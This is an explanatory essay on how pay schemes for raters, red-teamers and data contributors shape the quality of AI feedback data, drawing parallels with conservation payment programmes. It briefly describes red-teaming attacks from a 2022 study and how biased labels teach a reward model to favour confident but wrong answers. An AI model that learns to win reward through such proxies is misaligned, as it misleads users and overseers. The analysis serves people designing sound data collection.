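# How paying people for AI feedback and oversight data affects its quality

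## What is bought from raters, red-teamers and data contributors

AI developers pay people to compare a model's answers, to search for ways of making it fail, and to supply conversations and opinions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of it. At that stage it writes fluently but isn't much use, so people have to show it what a good answer looks like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

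Alignment data are the human judgments, discovered failures and conversations that developers use to train, test or oversee an AI system so that it behaves as intended. Raters are paid to judge, rank, correct or write model answers. Red-teamers try to make a model fail so that the developer can fix the failure. Data contributors provide conversations, votes or other material without being hired as raters or red-teamers. Data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI often recruit the raters and sell their work to developers.

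The way buyers pay for AI data affects what they get. A rater paid per item has a reason to work quickly, regardless of what the developer wants. Governments and charities that pay landowners to protect nature have faced similar problems for decades, so buyers of AI data can compare their own experience with theirs.

### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using raters' judgments to train a model. In Lambert's outline, the developer trains a model to follow instructions, collects human preferences to train a second model that predicts them, and then optimises the first model to score highly on the second.

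Suppose a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe for them. The model writes two answers. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B assures the user that there is no problem. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer receives the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, which together are called a preference pair.

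Buyers often want more than one opinion on a pair of responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, researchers asked Scale AI to send each pair to three to five raters, who judged it independently. Some disagreements cancelled out, and 22% of samples ended with no overall preference.

The developer now trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction about raters is the Bradley–Terry model:

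$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 3 raises the chance to 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 give 73% again, because only the difference between the scores matters. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons rather than a measuring device.

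Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A label favouring A widens the gap between the scores with a push of 0.27, which is one minus 0.73, while a label favouring B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If A is in fact the better response, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and one mistaken label has almost three times the effect of one correct label.

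In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. No rater needs to see these answers. Some developers leave out the reward model and update the language model directly from the pairs, a variant that *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Either way, a judgement that takes one rater a few seconds can influence the model's answers to questions that rater never saw.

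Preference pairs no longer make up most of the data that AI companies buy. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, much of the interest in post-training was in RLHF. Lambert now counts it as one of three parts, alongside worked examples of following instructions and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether code runs. Few jobs outside software have results that a computer can check this way, so AI companies are paying professionals to write substitutes. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), reports that some people write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain, and others grade those rubrics. Others write the ideal answer, called the "golden output", or set out the reasoning that leads to it step by step. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives,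 2026) compares writing rubrics to designing a bar exam. A careless rubric can do more harm than a careless label because a developer can use it to grade any number of answers.

### Failures and conversations

A red-teamer sells prompts that draw bad answers from the model, together with those answers. The developer can train the model to answer the prompts properly and keep them as tests for the next version. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sorted about 3% of its collected attacks by type of harm. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common types. Among the five most common, attempts to get help with non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. A count of attacks doesn't show this difference in success, and developers presumably most want to find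 the subtle attacks.

Vendors also buy requests that the model cannot yet carry out. Dzieza's interviewees call these "stumpers", and they get harder to find as models improve. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he was lucky to submit one a week. If he had been paid a fixed price per failure, his income would have fallen by about three quarters for the same effort.

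Data contributors supply real user requests, which hired people find difficult to fake. Raters can then be asked to judge these conversations. One person Dzieza interviewed spent a project judging chats that seemed to come from real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Contributors also vote on public comparison sites, where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The operator can use the votes to rank the models, and a developer can use them as preference pairs.

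### Forms of pay

| Form | What the person receives | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | A rate for time worked | Logged time, and keeping a place on the project |
| Piece rate | A fixed sum for each completed item | The number of items the buyer accepts |
| Bonus | An extra sum on top of basic pay | Passing a check, such as agreement with known answers |
| Bounty | A sum for each failure found | A failure that the buyer accepts as real and within the rules |
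| Prize | A sum for the best entries in a contest | Rank against the other entrants |
| Free access | Use of a model or site without charge | Using the service and letting the operator keep the data |

Each entry in the right-hand column is something the buyer can see and hopes will come with good judgment. Hourly pay interferes with judgment least, since careful and careless raters earn the same for an hour, but it doesn't reward care. The forms of pay also mix. For example, an hourly rate with a target time for each task works partly as a piece rate. Bonuses also vary. Liu and colleagues compare a contract with two levels of pay, where a rater either reaches the higher level or misses it, with one in which pay rises steadily with measured quality.

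### What the work pays in 2026

In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor put the average pay for the jobs it fills at $105 an hour, with as much as $350 for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for generalists who check AI search results.

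These rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) used records from the hiring and payroll company Deel, which counted more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide at the end of 2025. Of these, 30.3% earned $15 to $20 an hour and 6.1% earned $100 or more. An interviewer at Australia's ADM+S research centre heard of specialist tasks that paid A$400 to A$800 an hour, but these were rare. Most of the ten people interviewed did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the Deel figures.

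Rates also differ widely between vendors. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' daily count of advertised jobs, showed that law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents paid a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller company. The category is broad, so some of that gap may reflect different tasks. Red-teaming and safety work had a median of $90, from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. Rates can also drop for the same work. Dzieza reports that in November 2025 Mercor closed a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited the thousands of people on it to do identical work for $16.

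Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from The New York Times. That is roughly $135 per person per day, or about an hour and a quarter of work at the company's average rate. Either most contractors work little on a given day, or the average rate describes the jobs on offer better than the hours people get. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. About 91% of it came from developers of large AI models, and about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors.

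Low piece-rate pay in this business predates the lawyer's $400. Anthropic recruited some of the red-teamers for its 2022 study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where people earn more by finishing tasks faster. Low-paid work still exists, and in Cunningham's account data annotators in the Philippines earn $15 an hour.

### Paying landowners to protect nature

Payments for ecosystem services (PES) go to farmers and other land users who manage their land in a way that benefits other people, for instance by keeping a forest that holds back floodwater. Participation is voluntary, and payment is conditional on managing the land as agreed. The benefit should also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the payment. Some definitions leave out additionality, and programmes often lack the data to show it.

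Farmers in Jamestown, Rhode Island, usually cut their hay twice a year, which destroys the habitat of birds that nest in the grass. Economists raised $9,800 from residents, in sums of $5 to $200, and used it to compensate three farms for cutting less often and buying hay elsewhere, which gave the birds time to nest. If one of the farmers had already planned to leave the field uncut, the residents would have paid that farmer without helping any birds.

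Buyers of conservation and buyers of AI data share three problems, one of which is that they may pay for something that would have happened anyway. Landowners who never meant to clear their forest are the most eager to accept money for keeping it, because they give up nothing by agreeing. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the people whose participation is worth least to the buyer. An AI developer can likewise pay for chats that users would have supplied anyway, or for reports of failures that its own staff already knew about.

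People can also game the measure that determines their pay. If a conservation buyer pays for tree cover, for example, a landowner can plant a single species and still get paid while the wildlife the buyer cared about disappears. For raters, the measure may be agreement with a known answer or the number of items finished. Payment can also weaken the wish to help, which economists call crowding out. Someone who protected a stream out of neighbourliness, or reported a chatbot's dangerous answer out of concern, may come to see the act as a job and stop when the payments end.

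### How payment corrupts data

Data count as corrupted when the way people are paid causes the data to lose the judgment or discovery that the buyer paid for. This excludes errors and disagreements that have other causes. An honest rater who knows too little medicine will mislabel the ibuprofen pair under any contract, and two honest raters may want different things from an answer. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that typically 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are faulty, and attributes this to carelessness, lack of knowledge and social bias. Pay can cause the carelessness, but the figure does not separate the causes, so it is at best a loose upper limit on the damage from bad payment rules.

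Random labels are the simplest kind. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater who attends to a pair of answers chooses as a person drawn at random from the population would, and otherwise in effect flips a coin. Suppose 73% of attentive people prefer answer A, but raters attend to only 60% of pairs. The share of labels for A falls to 64%, and the gap in scores that the reward model learns shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. If the coin flips are spread evenly over the data, they weaken the preference for A without reversing it, and buying more labels helps. In practice they probably cluster on long and difficult pairs, which take the most time to judge carefully and where the developer most needs raters' attention.

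Copied labels are harder to detect because they look like agreement. If five raters copy from one another or from the same chatbot, the developer pays for five opinions but gets only one, and the work will score very well on checks based on agreement. People also use chatbots for tasks other than labeling. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose job was to stump a model and whose target time per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She asked two chatbots how to make her prompt unanswerable, then had another make it sound less like AI writing. Data vendors strictly forbid this because they sell verified human expertise.

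Biased labels err in one direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a rater whose pay depends on speed has little time to judge more than the tone. If 60% of hurried raters choose the confident answer B about ibuprofen, the reward model learns to score B about 0.4 above A. More labels from the same raters will make that estimate more precise without removing the bias, which is why bias worries developers more than an equal amount of random error does.

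Red-teamers can corrupt data by supplying failures that are trivial or invented. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic's 2022 study, reports that some red-teamers settled on a template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with the letter Y, and changed X and Y to produce many attacks. These were real failures whenever the model complied, but the developer learned almost nothing from them after the first few. The study attributes them to workers' incentive to complete as many tasks as possible in the time available. Red-teamers can also invent failures by staging a fault or exaggerating a harmless answer to collect the money.

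### Where forests and judgments differ

A buyer who doubts a landowner's word can compare satellite images years later to see whether the trees are still standing. An image of an uncut Jamestown hayfield would not show whether any chicks survived there, but it would still be evidence that the landowner did not produce. A developer buying judgments from raters often has no such independent evidence. The developer can look up or test some answers, such as those in arithmetic or code, but Liu and colleagues point out that a typical preference pair has no true label, because raters may legitimately differ. The quality of the finished model is no substitute, because it is known only later and reflects all the raters' work combined.

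The consequences of a mistake differ too. A conservation programme that pays for a forest that was never in danger loses only money, and so does a developer that pays for an honest label it did not need. But a corrupted label is worse than no label, because training moves the model towards it. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which noisy or flipped labels markedly worsened the trained model. A developer can throw out a bad batch after spotting it, but bad batches are hard to spot because there are no right answers to compare them with.

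## Whether the payment buys anything new

The additionality of a payment, whether for a forest or a label, is the difference between two outcomes:

$$\text{additionality} = \text{outcome with the payment} - \text{outcome without the payment}$$

If a landowner keeps ten hectares of forest under a contract and would have kept eight anyway, the contract has preserved two more. The buyer can check the ten hectares on a satellite image, but nobody can observe what the owner would have done without the contract, so researchers have to estimate it from similar owners who didn't have one.

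### Why cheap sellers tend to add little

A landowner signs a conservation contract when the payment exceeds her cost of complying, so even a low payment attracts owners who never meant to clear their forest.

Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, give an example in which there is one landowner at each whole-number cost of conserving from −5 to 10. Owners with negative costs benefit from their forest and would keep it without payment. A programme that offers 5 attracts the ten owners whose cost is below 5, but the five with negative costs change nothing. If each forest saved is worth 10 to the public, the programme pays out 50 and gains 50. It would have gained 100 if all ten had conserved only because of the payment. Raising the price to 6 saves one more forest, but all eleven owners now receive the higher price, so the programme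 pays 16 more for a forest worth 10.

The price of a hectare is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an additional hectare, which is the price divided by the share of enrolled hectares that are additional. Costa Rica based its payment of $40 a hectare on what cattle pasture earns, according to *From Local Lessons to Global Scale* (2025), a review of conservation payments by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action. If three quarters of the enrolled hectares would have stayed forest anyway, the programme pays for four hectares to gain one, and that one costs $160. The three-quarters figure comes from the United States, and Costa Rica's may be higher or lower. The payment is still worthwhile if a hectare of forest is worth more than $160. A government that also wants to reduce rural poverty may not mind that $120 of this goes to landowners who did nothing new for it, but an AI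 developer seldom has a second purpose of that kind.

Owners also consider the obstacles to signing up, such as forms, meetings and the fear that the contract is a trick. Jack and Jayachandran add these obstacles to their example. When the obstacles are unrelated to an owner's cost of conserving, they mostly deter the owners with the least to gain from the contract, and only one of the six who still enrol is additional, meaning that the owner would not have conserved without the payment. When the obstacles fall mainly on owners who would have conserved anyway, nine enrol and five of them are additional, a slightly higher share than with no obstacles.

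### The Conservation Reserve Program

The US Department of Agriculture has run the Conservation Reserve Program since 1985. It pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production for ten years and plant grass or trees or create wildlife habitat. Owners bid for contracts by naming a yearly rent and choosing what they will plant. The department scores each bid, giving points for environmentally sensitive land, the planting and a low rent, and accepts every bid above a threshold. It scores bids as if all of the land would otherwise grow crops.

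*Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) tested that assumption by matching bids from seven auctions between 2009 and 2021 with satellite records of land use. Bidders could not know the exact cut-off in advance, so landowners who narrowly won should resemble those who narrowly lost in everything except the contract. Comparing the two groups is called a regression discontinuity design. Before the auctions, both groups cropped the same share of their land. Afterwards, the winners' share was about eight percentage points lower than the losers'.

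That gap is small for the amount of land the contracts covered. The average bidder offered about a third of her land, so the gap would have been around 30 points if every narrow winner had otherwise planned to farm the fields she offered. Aspelund and Russo's estimates of the share who would have farmed that land without a contract range from 21% to 31% and average 26%, so roughly three out of four winners near the threshold would have left it uncropped anyway. At the average bid of $83 an acre, each acre near the threshold that is left uncropped because of a contract costs over $300 a year.

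Aspelund and Russo inspected aerial photographs of more than 1,000 contracted fields and found no sign that winners had taken the money and kept farming, which could also have produced the small gap. Winners also didn't plough up other fields to make up for the ones they retired. The owners kept to their contracts, and doing so cost most of them little.

Aspelund and Russo tested whether low bidders were the least additional by using the 2016 auction, which rejected 82% of bidders. What the rejected owners did with the fields they had offered shows what they do without a contract. Those who had asked for lower rents were more likely to leave the fields uncropped. This adverse selection persisted among owners with similar soil and similar past land use, and it was especially strong for contracts to plant or maintain trees. An auction that favours low rents therefore favours the owners whose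 land use a contract changes least.

Aspelund and Russo then used the bids to estimate each landowner's costs and simulated other ways of scoring. They measured each auction's gain as the environmental benefits it added minus the costs to landowners. The existing auction's gain is $126 million, only 15% of what an ideal choice of landowners would achieve. Adjusting the points for each type of planting to reflect how likely it was to be additional raised the gain by $128 million. Adjusting the points for the land itself, using soil productivity and erosion to predict additionality, added $46 million, and awarding fewer contracts added $110 million. The full redesign raised the gain by $284 million per auction and reduced government spending. A more efficient auction format that ignored additionality did slightly worse than the existing one.

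These gains come from a model, and landowners may react to a new rule in ways the model leaves out. Aspelund and Russo kept recent land use out of their scoring rule for that reason. Recent land use would help predict who conserves land only when paid, but owners could plough up idle land to improve their score. Carbon projects can similarly profit by overstating the threat to a forest.

The programme still had value despite its low additionality. For the basic contract, Aspelund and Russo estimate that the best single price would yield a gain of $14.66 per acre each year. Paying the full value of a conserved acre, as if every acre were additional, would cause losses of $11.79, or 80% of that gain, because the high price draws in owners whose costs exceed the benefit they add.

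### Paying for all of the forest or none

A redesigned auction needs a prediction about each owner. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) tested a simpler change, a contract that required owners to enrol all of their forest or none of it. If owners can enrol only part of their forest, someone with 20 hectares who wants to clear four can enrol the other 16, clear the four and collect payment without having changed any plans.

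Sixty-four landholders from five communities in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, took part in a trial after the national forest programme had turned down their applications for lack of funds. A random draw gave 31 of them a full-enrolment contract, which covered all their forest, and 33 the usual contract, which covered only the parcels they had put forward in their applications. Both contracts paid 1,000 pesos (about $50) a hectare after a year, and paid nothing to an owner who cleared enrolled forest. Owners had put forward only about half of their forest when they could choose.

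Owners with the usual contract cleared 14.2% of their forest during the study. The full-enrolment contract lowered that by 5.7 percentage points, or 41% by the study's calculation. Nearly all of the difference came from the parcels that owners had wanted to leave out, where owners with the usual contract cleared 28.8% of the forest and owners with the full contract cleared 13.5 percentage points less. On the parcels that owners had chosen to enrol, the usual group cleared 1.9% and the full contract made almost no difference, evidently because owners had chosen parcels they did not plan to clear.

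The stricter contract deterred more landholders. Of the 31 who received it, 22 complied (71%), compared with 30 of the 33 who received the usual contract (91%). The stricter contract still saved more forest in total because each person who complied gave up more clearing.

It also cost nearly twice as much, 591,000 pesos against 313,400, but the cost of each hectare saved fell from $2,143 to $448, a 4.8-fold improvement. Every landholder received an offer of payment, so the trial alone could not show how much forest the usual contract saves compared with no contract. To calculate the improvement, Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues relied on an earlier study in the region, which implied that the usual contract saves 1.1% of an owner's forest a year. If the true effect were twice as large, the improvement would be about 2.8-fold.

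The 41% figure gives every patch of forest equal weight, so owners of large forests affect it more. When each landholder gets equal weight, total deforestation does not differ significantly between the two contracts, because the full contract worked for owners with more forest than the median and not for the rest. The reduction on parcels that owners had wanted to leave out is significant with either weighting. The contract also lasted only a year and was enforced more strictly than the government's. Owners may be less willing to give up all clearing for the five years of a normal contract.

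An earlier trial in Uganda also required owners to enrol all of their forest, but compared payment with no payment. It is described in *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies. Researchers selected 60 of 121 villages at random, and a local charity offered forest owners there $28 a hectare each year to leave their trees standing. Only 32% of owners joined, but tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with the programme and by 9.1% in the others. The payments could have saved nothing if they had gone only to owners who would have kept their trees anyway, since about a third of owners in the villages without the programme lost no tree cover overall.

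Jack and Jayachandran found a possible reason in the paperwork. Owners who had signed a contract before were ten percentage points more likely to join, and they also tended to clear more forest. Unfamiliarity with contracts seems to have deterred some owners who would have left their trees alone anyway. The charity had not planned this, and a different hurdle could just as easily have deterred the owners who would otherwise have cleared forest.

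J-PAL's *Improving the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies Through Self-Selection in Malawi* describes a tree-planting programme in which an agroforestry centre gave some contracts to the lowest bidders in an auction and others to farmers by lottery. Each farmer planted 50 seedlings and earned money for every tree alive at inspections over three years. The auction winners kept 15% more trees alive than the lottery winners, at a cost of $8.44 per surviving tree, which was $2.51 less. But farmers who won a contract in the lottery planted no more trees in total than farmers who lost. They seem to have put the paid-for seedlings where they would have planted trees anyway. A count of surviving trees therefore doesn't show how many were planted because of the payment.

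### Raters who ask a chatbot

If a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer pays a person's wage for a chatbot's label, which it could have gotten from its own model for very little. The label may well be correct, but the payment buys nothing new. Even if the rater used a rival company's model, the developer could have bought that model's label directly.

Copying is also the fastest way to do the work, so paying per item rewards it. If 30% of raters copy, and each finishes three times as many items as a careful rater, the copiers supply 56% of the labels. If the developer cuts the rate, the careful raters leave first, because each label takes them longer.

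Entry tests can make this selection worse. A long written test takes a careful applicant an evening, but someone who uses a chatbot can finish it in minutes. This is the harmful kind of hurdle in Jack and Jayachandran's example, because it takes the least time for the people who contribute least. A short supervised test would take both applicants the same time, and only the careful one could pass it unaided.

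*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how many crowd workers use language models. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% relied on them to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, said that they used models for open-ended questions. The 34% is probably low, because some users presumably didn't admit it. Both figures concern writing tasks for researchers and don't give a rate for the raters whom data vendors hire. Those raters often earn more and have more to lose if the vendor catches them, but the retail expert whom Josh Dzieza interviewed still used chatbots on the job.

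Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for free-text answers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. This 44% doesn't measure what share of answers came from a model, because a researcher who spotted one such answer counts the same as one who spotted hundreds, and one who never checked counts as having seen none. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowd work, 60% had noticed such answers. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

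Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste. Earlier research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues found that such measures reduce AI use but don't end it. The most common clues were AI-sounding writing and suspiciously fast completion, each used by 64% of the 44. When they suspected AI use, 57% excluded the answers, while 14% kept at least some of them in the data with no special treatment.

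When a rater chooses between two answers, the buyer can't use writing style to detect whether a chatbot made the choice, because the rater writes nothing. The buyer can only check how long the rater took, and a rater who knows this can wait a minute before clicking.

### Why copied labels share their errors

A copied label can be more accurate than an honest one and still make the dataset worse. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently and each is right 80% of the time. Because their mistakes often fall on different pairs, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose two of the three copy from the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time. Their matching labels always form the majority, so the majority is right only 85% of the time and the honest rater's work has no effect on it.

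Hiring more raters would normally make the majority answer more accurate. With five honest raters, it would be right 94% of the time. But if most of the raters copy from that chatbot, the majority's accuracy stays at 85% however many the developer hires.

Shared errors do the most harm when the chatbot and the developer's model have the same weaknesses, which is likely if they learned from similar text. In the earlier question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, if both models favour the confident but wrong answer, the developer needs a person to object. A worker who copies the chatbot's label approves the answer instead, and training on that label reinforces the mistake the developer was paying to find.

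A copied opinion may contain no error to find, but copying still removes differences between people's views. Velutharambath and colleagues cite studies in which help from language models made different people's writing more alike and suppressed less common points of view. If 20% of users dislike a certain tone and the chatbot always chooses it, the copied labels will show almost no objections.

### Where people still add something

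A developer can ask a model first, record its answer and then count how often raters depart from it. The Department of Agriculture cannot make a similar comparison for its conservation contracts, because it never sees the same field both with and without a contract. It is harder for the developer to tell whether the raters' departures are improvements.

Suppose a developer buys labels for 100 pairs at $1 each, and the raters disagree with the model on ten of them. If the raters are right about seven of the ten, the developer gets seven corrections and three new errors, a net gain of four corrections at $25 each. If it could identify in advance 20 pairs that include those ten, it could buy labels for only those 20 and pay $5 for each net correction.

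People may have little to correct when a model sorts texts by a written rule. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They had 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers classify the texts under identical instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often. For this kind of task, a buyer of crowd labels may be paying for noisier labels than a model can supply.

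Agreement does not show that labels are correct, and Nakamura and colleagues do not treat the students' labels as the truth. The students were the study's three authors, and their instructions followed a template based on research into prompting models, which may have helped the models. But the main findings held when they used the original, more detailed instructions from three published papers.

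Models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people did, and clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Some apparently bad labelling therefore comes from ambiguous texts or vague instructions. In such cases, a developer may gain more by paying one expert to rewrite the instructions than by buying another thousand labels.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest asking several models and sending people only the texts on which the models disagree. Like Aspelund and Russo's scoring rule, this directs money to the cases where it is most likely to change the outcome. But it would miss errors that all the models share, because no person would check the texts on which the models agree. To catch these errors, a developer would also need to send raters a random sample of those texts.

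Judging research is harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points, so the rerun is weak evidence that newer models are worse at this. It does suggest that labels copied from one of them would be close to random. An expert's own judgement is worth paying for here, because a developer that hired people who copy to save money would lose most of what it wanted.

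Payment also buys something new when a developer wants to know what people prefer. A model can predict how nurses will react to an answer about medication, perhaps well enough for many purposes, but only nurses can show whether the prediction is still accurate. Velutharambath and colleagues likewise consider AI help a greater threat to studies of human judgement than to tasks that involve looking up facts.

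### Giving raters whole batches

Raters who choose their own items can, like the landowners in Chiapas, select what they get paid for. At a piece rate, an easy pair pays as much as a hard one, so a rater who can skip pairs will label the easy ones, which the model probably gets right already. If the model gets 16 of the 20 pairs in a batch right, a rater can label those, return the other four and earn 80% of the money while teaching the developer almost nothing. Under a full-enrolment rule, the rater would have to label all 20 to be paid.

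The Mexican trial studied forests, so applying its result to labels is a prediction, and it may fail because raters' work is harder to check. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues could check every enrolled parcel by satellite and withhold payment from anyone who had cleared trees. But a rater who doesn't want to think about the four hard pairs can click at random or ask a chatbot, and the finished batch will look the same as one done carefully. Under the strict contract in Chiapas, more owners failed to comply, and those owners went unpaid. A similar contract for raters could lead to corrupted labels on the pairs the developer cares about most, which would do more harm than missing labels.

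Raters can be right to skip a pair of responses. A rater who knows no medicine helps the developer by leaving a pair about ibuprofen to somebody else. A developer that assigns whole batches would therefore have to match them to raters' knowledge first. It could also pay for "I can't tell" answers, but raters in a hurry would give those too, so it would need to ask a second person about some of those pairs.

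The developer could also let raters choose which pairs to rate and pay more for pairs on which models disagree, an approach similar to the redesigned conservation auction. The developer would have to set those prices before any rater saw the pairs. If prices depended on disagreement among raters, raters could raise them by disagreeing, just as a landowner could plough up a field to improve a score based on recent land use.

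A developer could test both ideas against free choice by assigning raters to the three arrangements at random. Experts who did not know which arrangement a label came from would then judge a sample of the hard pairs, including those that raters had skipped. The developer should compare the arrangements by their cost per correct label that its model would not have produced. Cost per label would favour free choice because it also counts labels the model would have produced anyway, much as a count of enrolled hectares made the usual contract in Chiapas look good.

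## How the level and form of pay affect care

Pay affects who accepts a job, how many items they finish and how carefully they judge each one. If a developer raises its rates and then gets better labels, it may have attracted better raters, or the raters it already had may be trying harder. A raise for existing raters improves their labels only if it makes them more careful or stops the good ones from leaving.

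### What a rater gains by skimming

Suppose a developer pays $0.50 for each preference pair. A rater who reads both answers carefully finishes 10 pairs an hour and earns $5, while one who skims finishes 30 and earns $15. The developer catches a share $q$ of the skimmed pairs and charges a penalty $P$ for each one. The skimmer's hourly earnings are then

$$30 \times (0.50 - qP) = 15 - 30qP$$

For careful rating to pay at least as well as skimming, the expected penalty for each skimmed pair, $qP$, must be at least $0.33, where $q$ is the chance that the developer catches the skimming and $P$ is the penalty. A skimmer saves four minutes a pair, which is worth $0.33 at the $5 an hour a careful rater earns. If the developer catches 5% of skimmed pairs, the penalty must be about $6.67, more than a careful rater earns in an hour.

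Refusing to pay for a bad label costs the rater only $0.50. If that were the only penalty, the developer would have to catch two thirds of skimmed pairs to remove the gain from skimming. Removing the rater from the project costs her more, but only if there is enough work left. At the careful rate, $6.67 is 80 minutes of work. The threat of removal therefore gives a rater good reason to be careful if she expects the project to last for months, but not if she expects it to close that afternoon.

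Checks that also flag careful work make this harder. If the developer wrongly penalises 2% of careful labels, the penalty has to rise to $7.69, and the careful rater's earnings fall to about $3.46 an hour.

A higher piece rate doesn't remove the incentive to skim. Doubling it to $1 a pair raises earnings to $10 an hour for careful work and $30 for skimming, so the expected penalty for each skimmed pair has to double too. If the penalty is losing the job, it doubles automatically because the job is worth twice as much, and the rater faces the same choice as before.

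Hourly pay removes the reward for speed without adding one for care. At $15 an hour, a rater who skims ten pairs in 20 minutes and rests for 40 earns as much as one who spends the full hour judging ten pairs carefully. A rater who skims for the whole hour labels 30 pairs at $0.50 each, compared with $1.50 each for the careful rater, so a manager who compares raters by cost per label will prefer the one who skims.

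### Who accepts the work and how much they do

*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) separated the effect of pay on who accepts a job from its effect on their work. Herbst recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific to type out sentences for five minutes. Most could choose between $0.03 for each correct sentence and a fixed payment, which Herbst set at random between the equivalents of $1.20 and $21 an hour. A control group of 302 could only take the piece rate. After the workers chose, but before they began, Herbst raised some of the fixed payments to the $21 level without warning. This produced groups who did the same task for the same pay but had accepted different offers.

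Herbst valued each worker's correct sentences at the piece rate and found an average output of $7.00 an hour. Among workers who were ultimately paid $21 an hour, those who had accepted offers of $3 or less produced $4.62 an hour, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $6.56. Since both groups were now paid the same, the gap reflects differences between the workers who had accepted low and high offers. People who type slowly or make many mistakes earn little on a piece rate, so even a low hourly offer can be worth accepting. The pattern remained after Herbst accounted for demographics and work experience, so a vendor could not have avoided it by reading workers' profiles.

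Switching from piece rate to hourly pay lowered a worker's output by $0.61 an hour, or 8.74% of the average. Surprise raises had no measurable effect on the work of people who had already accepted an offer, so a better hourly offer helped by attracting better workers.

Herbst's piece rate paid only for correct sentences, which a computer can count. A developer that pays for every label, right or wrong, might get fewer but better labels by switching to hourly pay. Herbst's main measure also combines speed with accuracy, so the 8.74% could come from slower typing, more mistakes or both. Five minutes is also too short for workers to get bored or start resenting the employer.

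In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which better-paid workers did more work but did it no better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money gave them no additional motivation. But a quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

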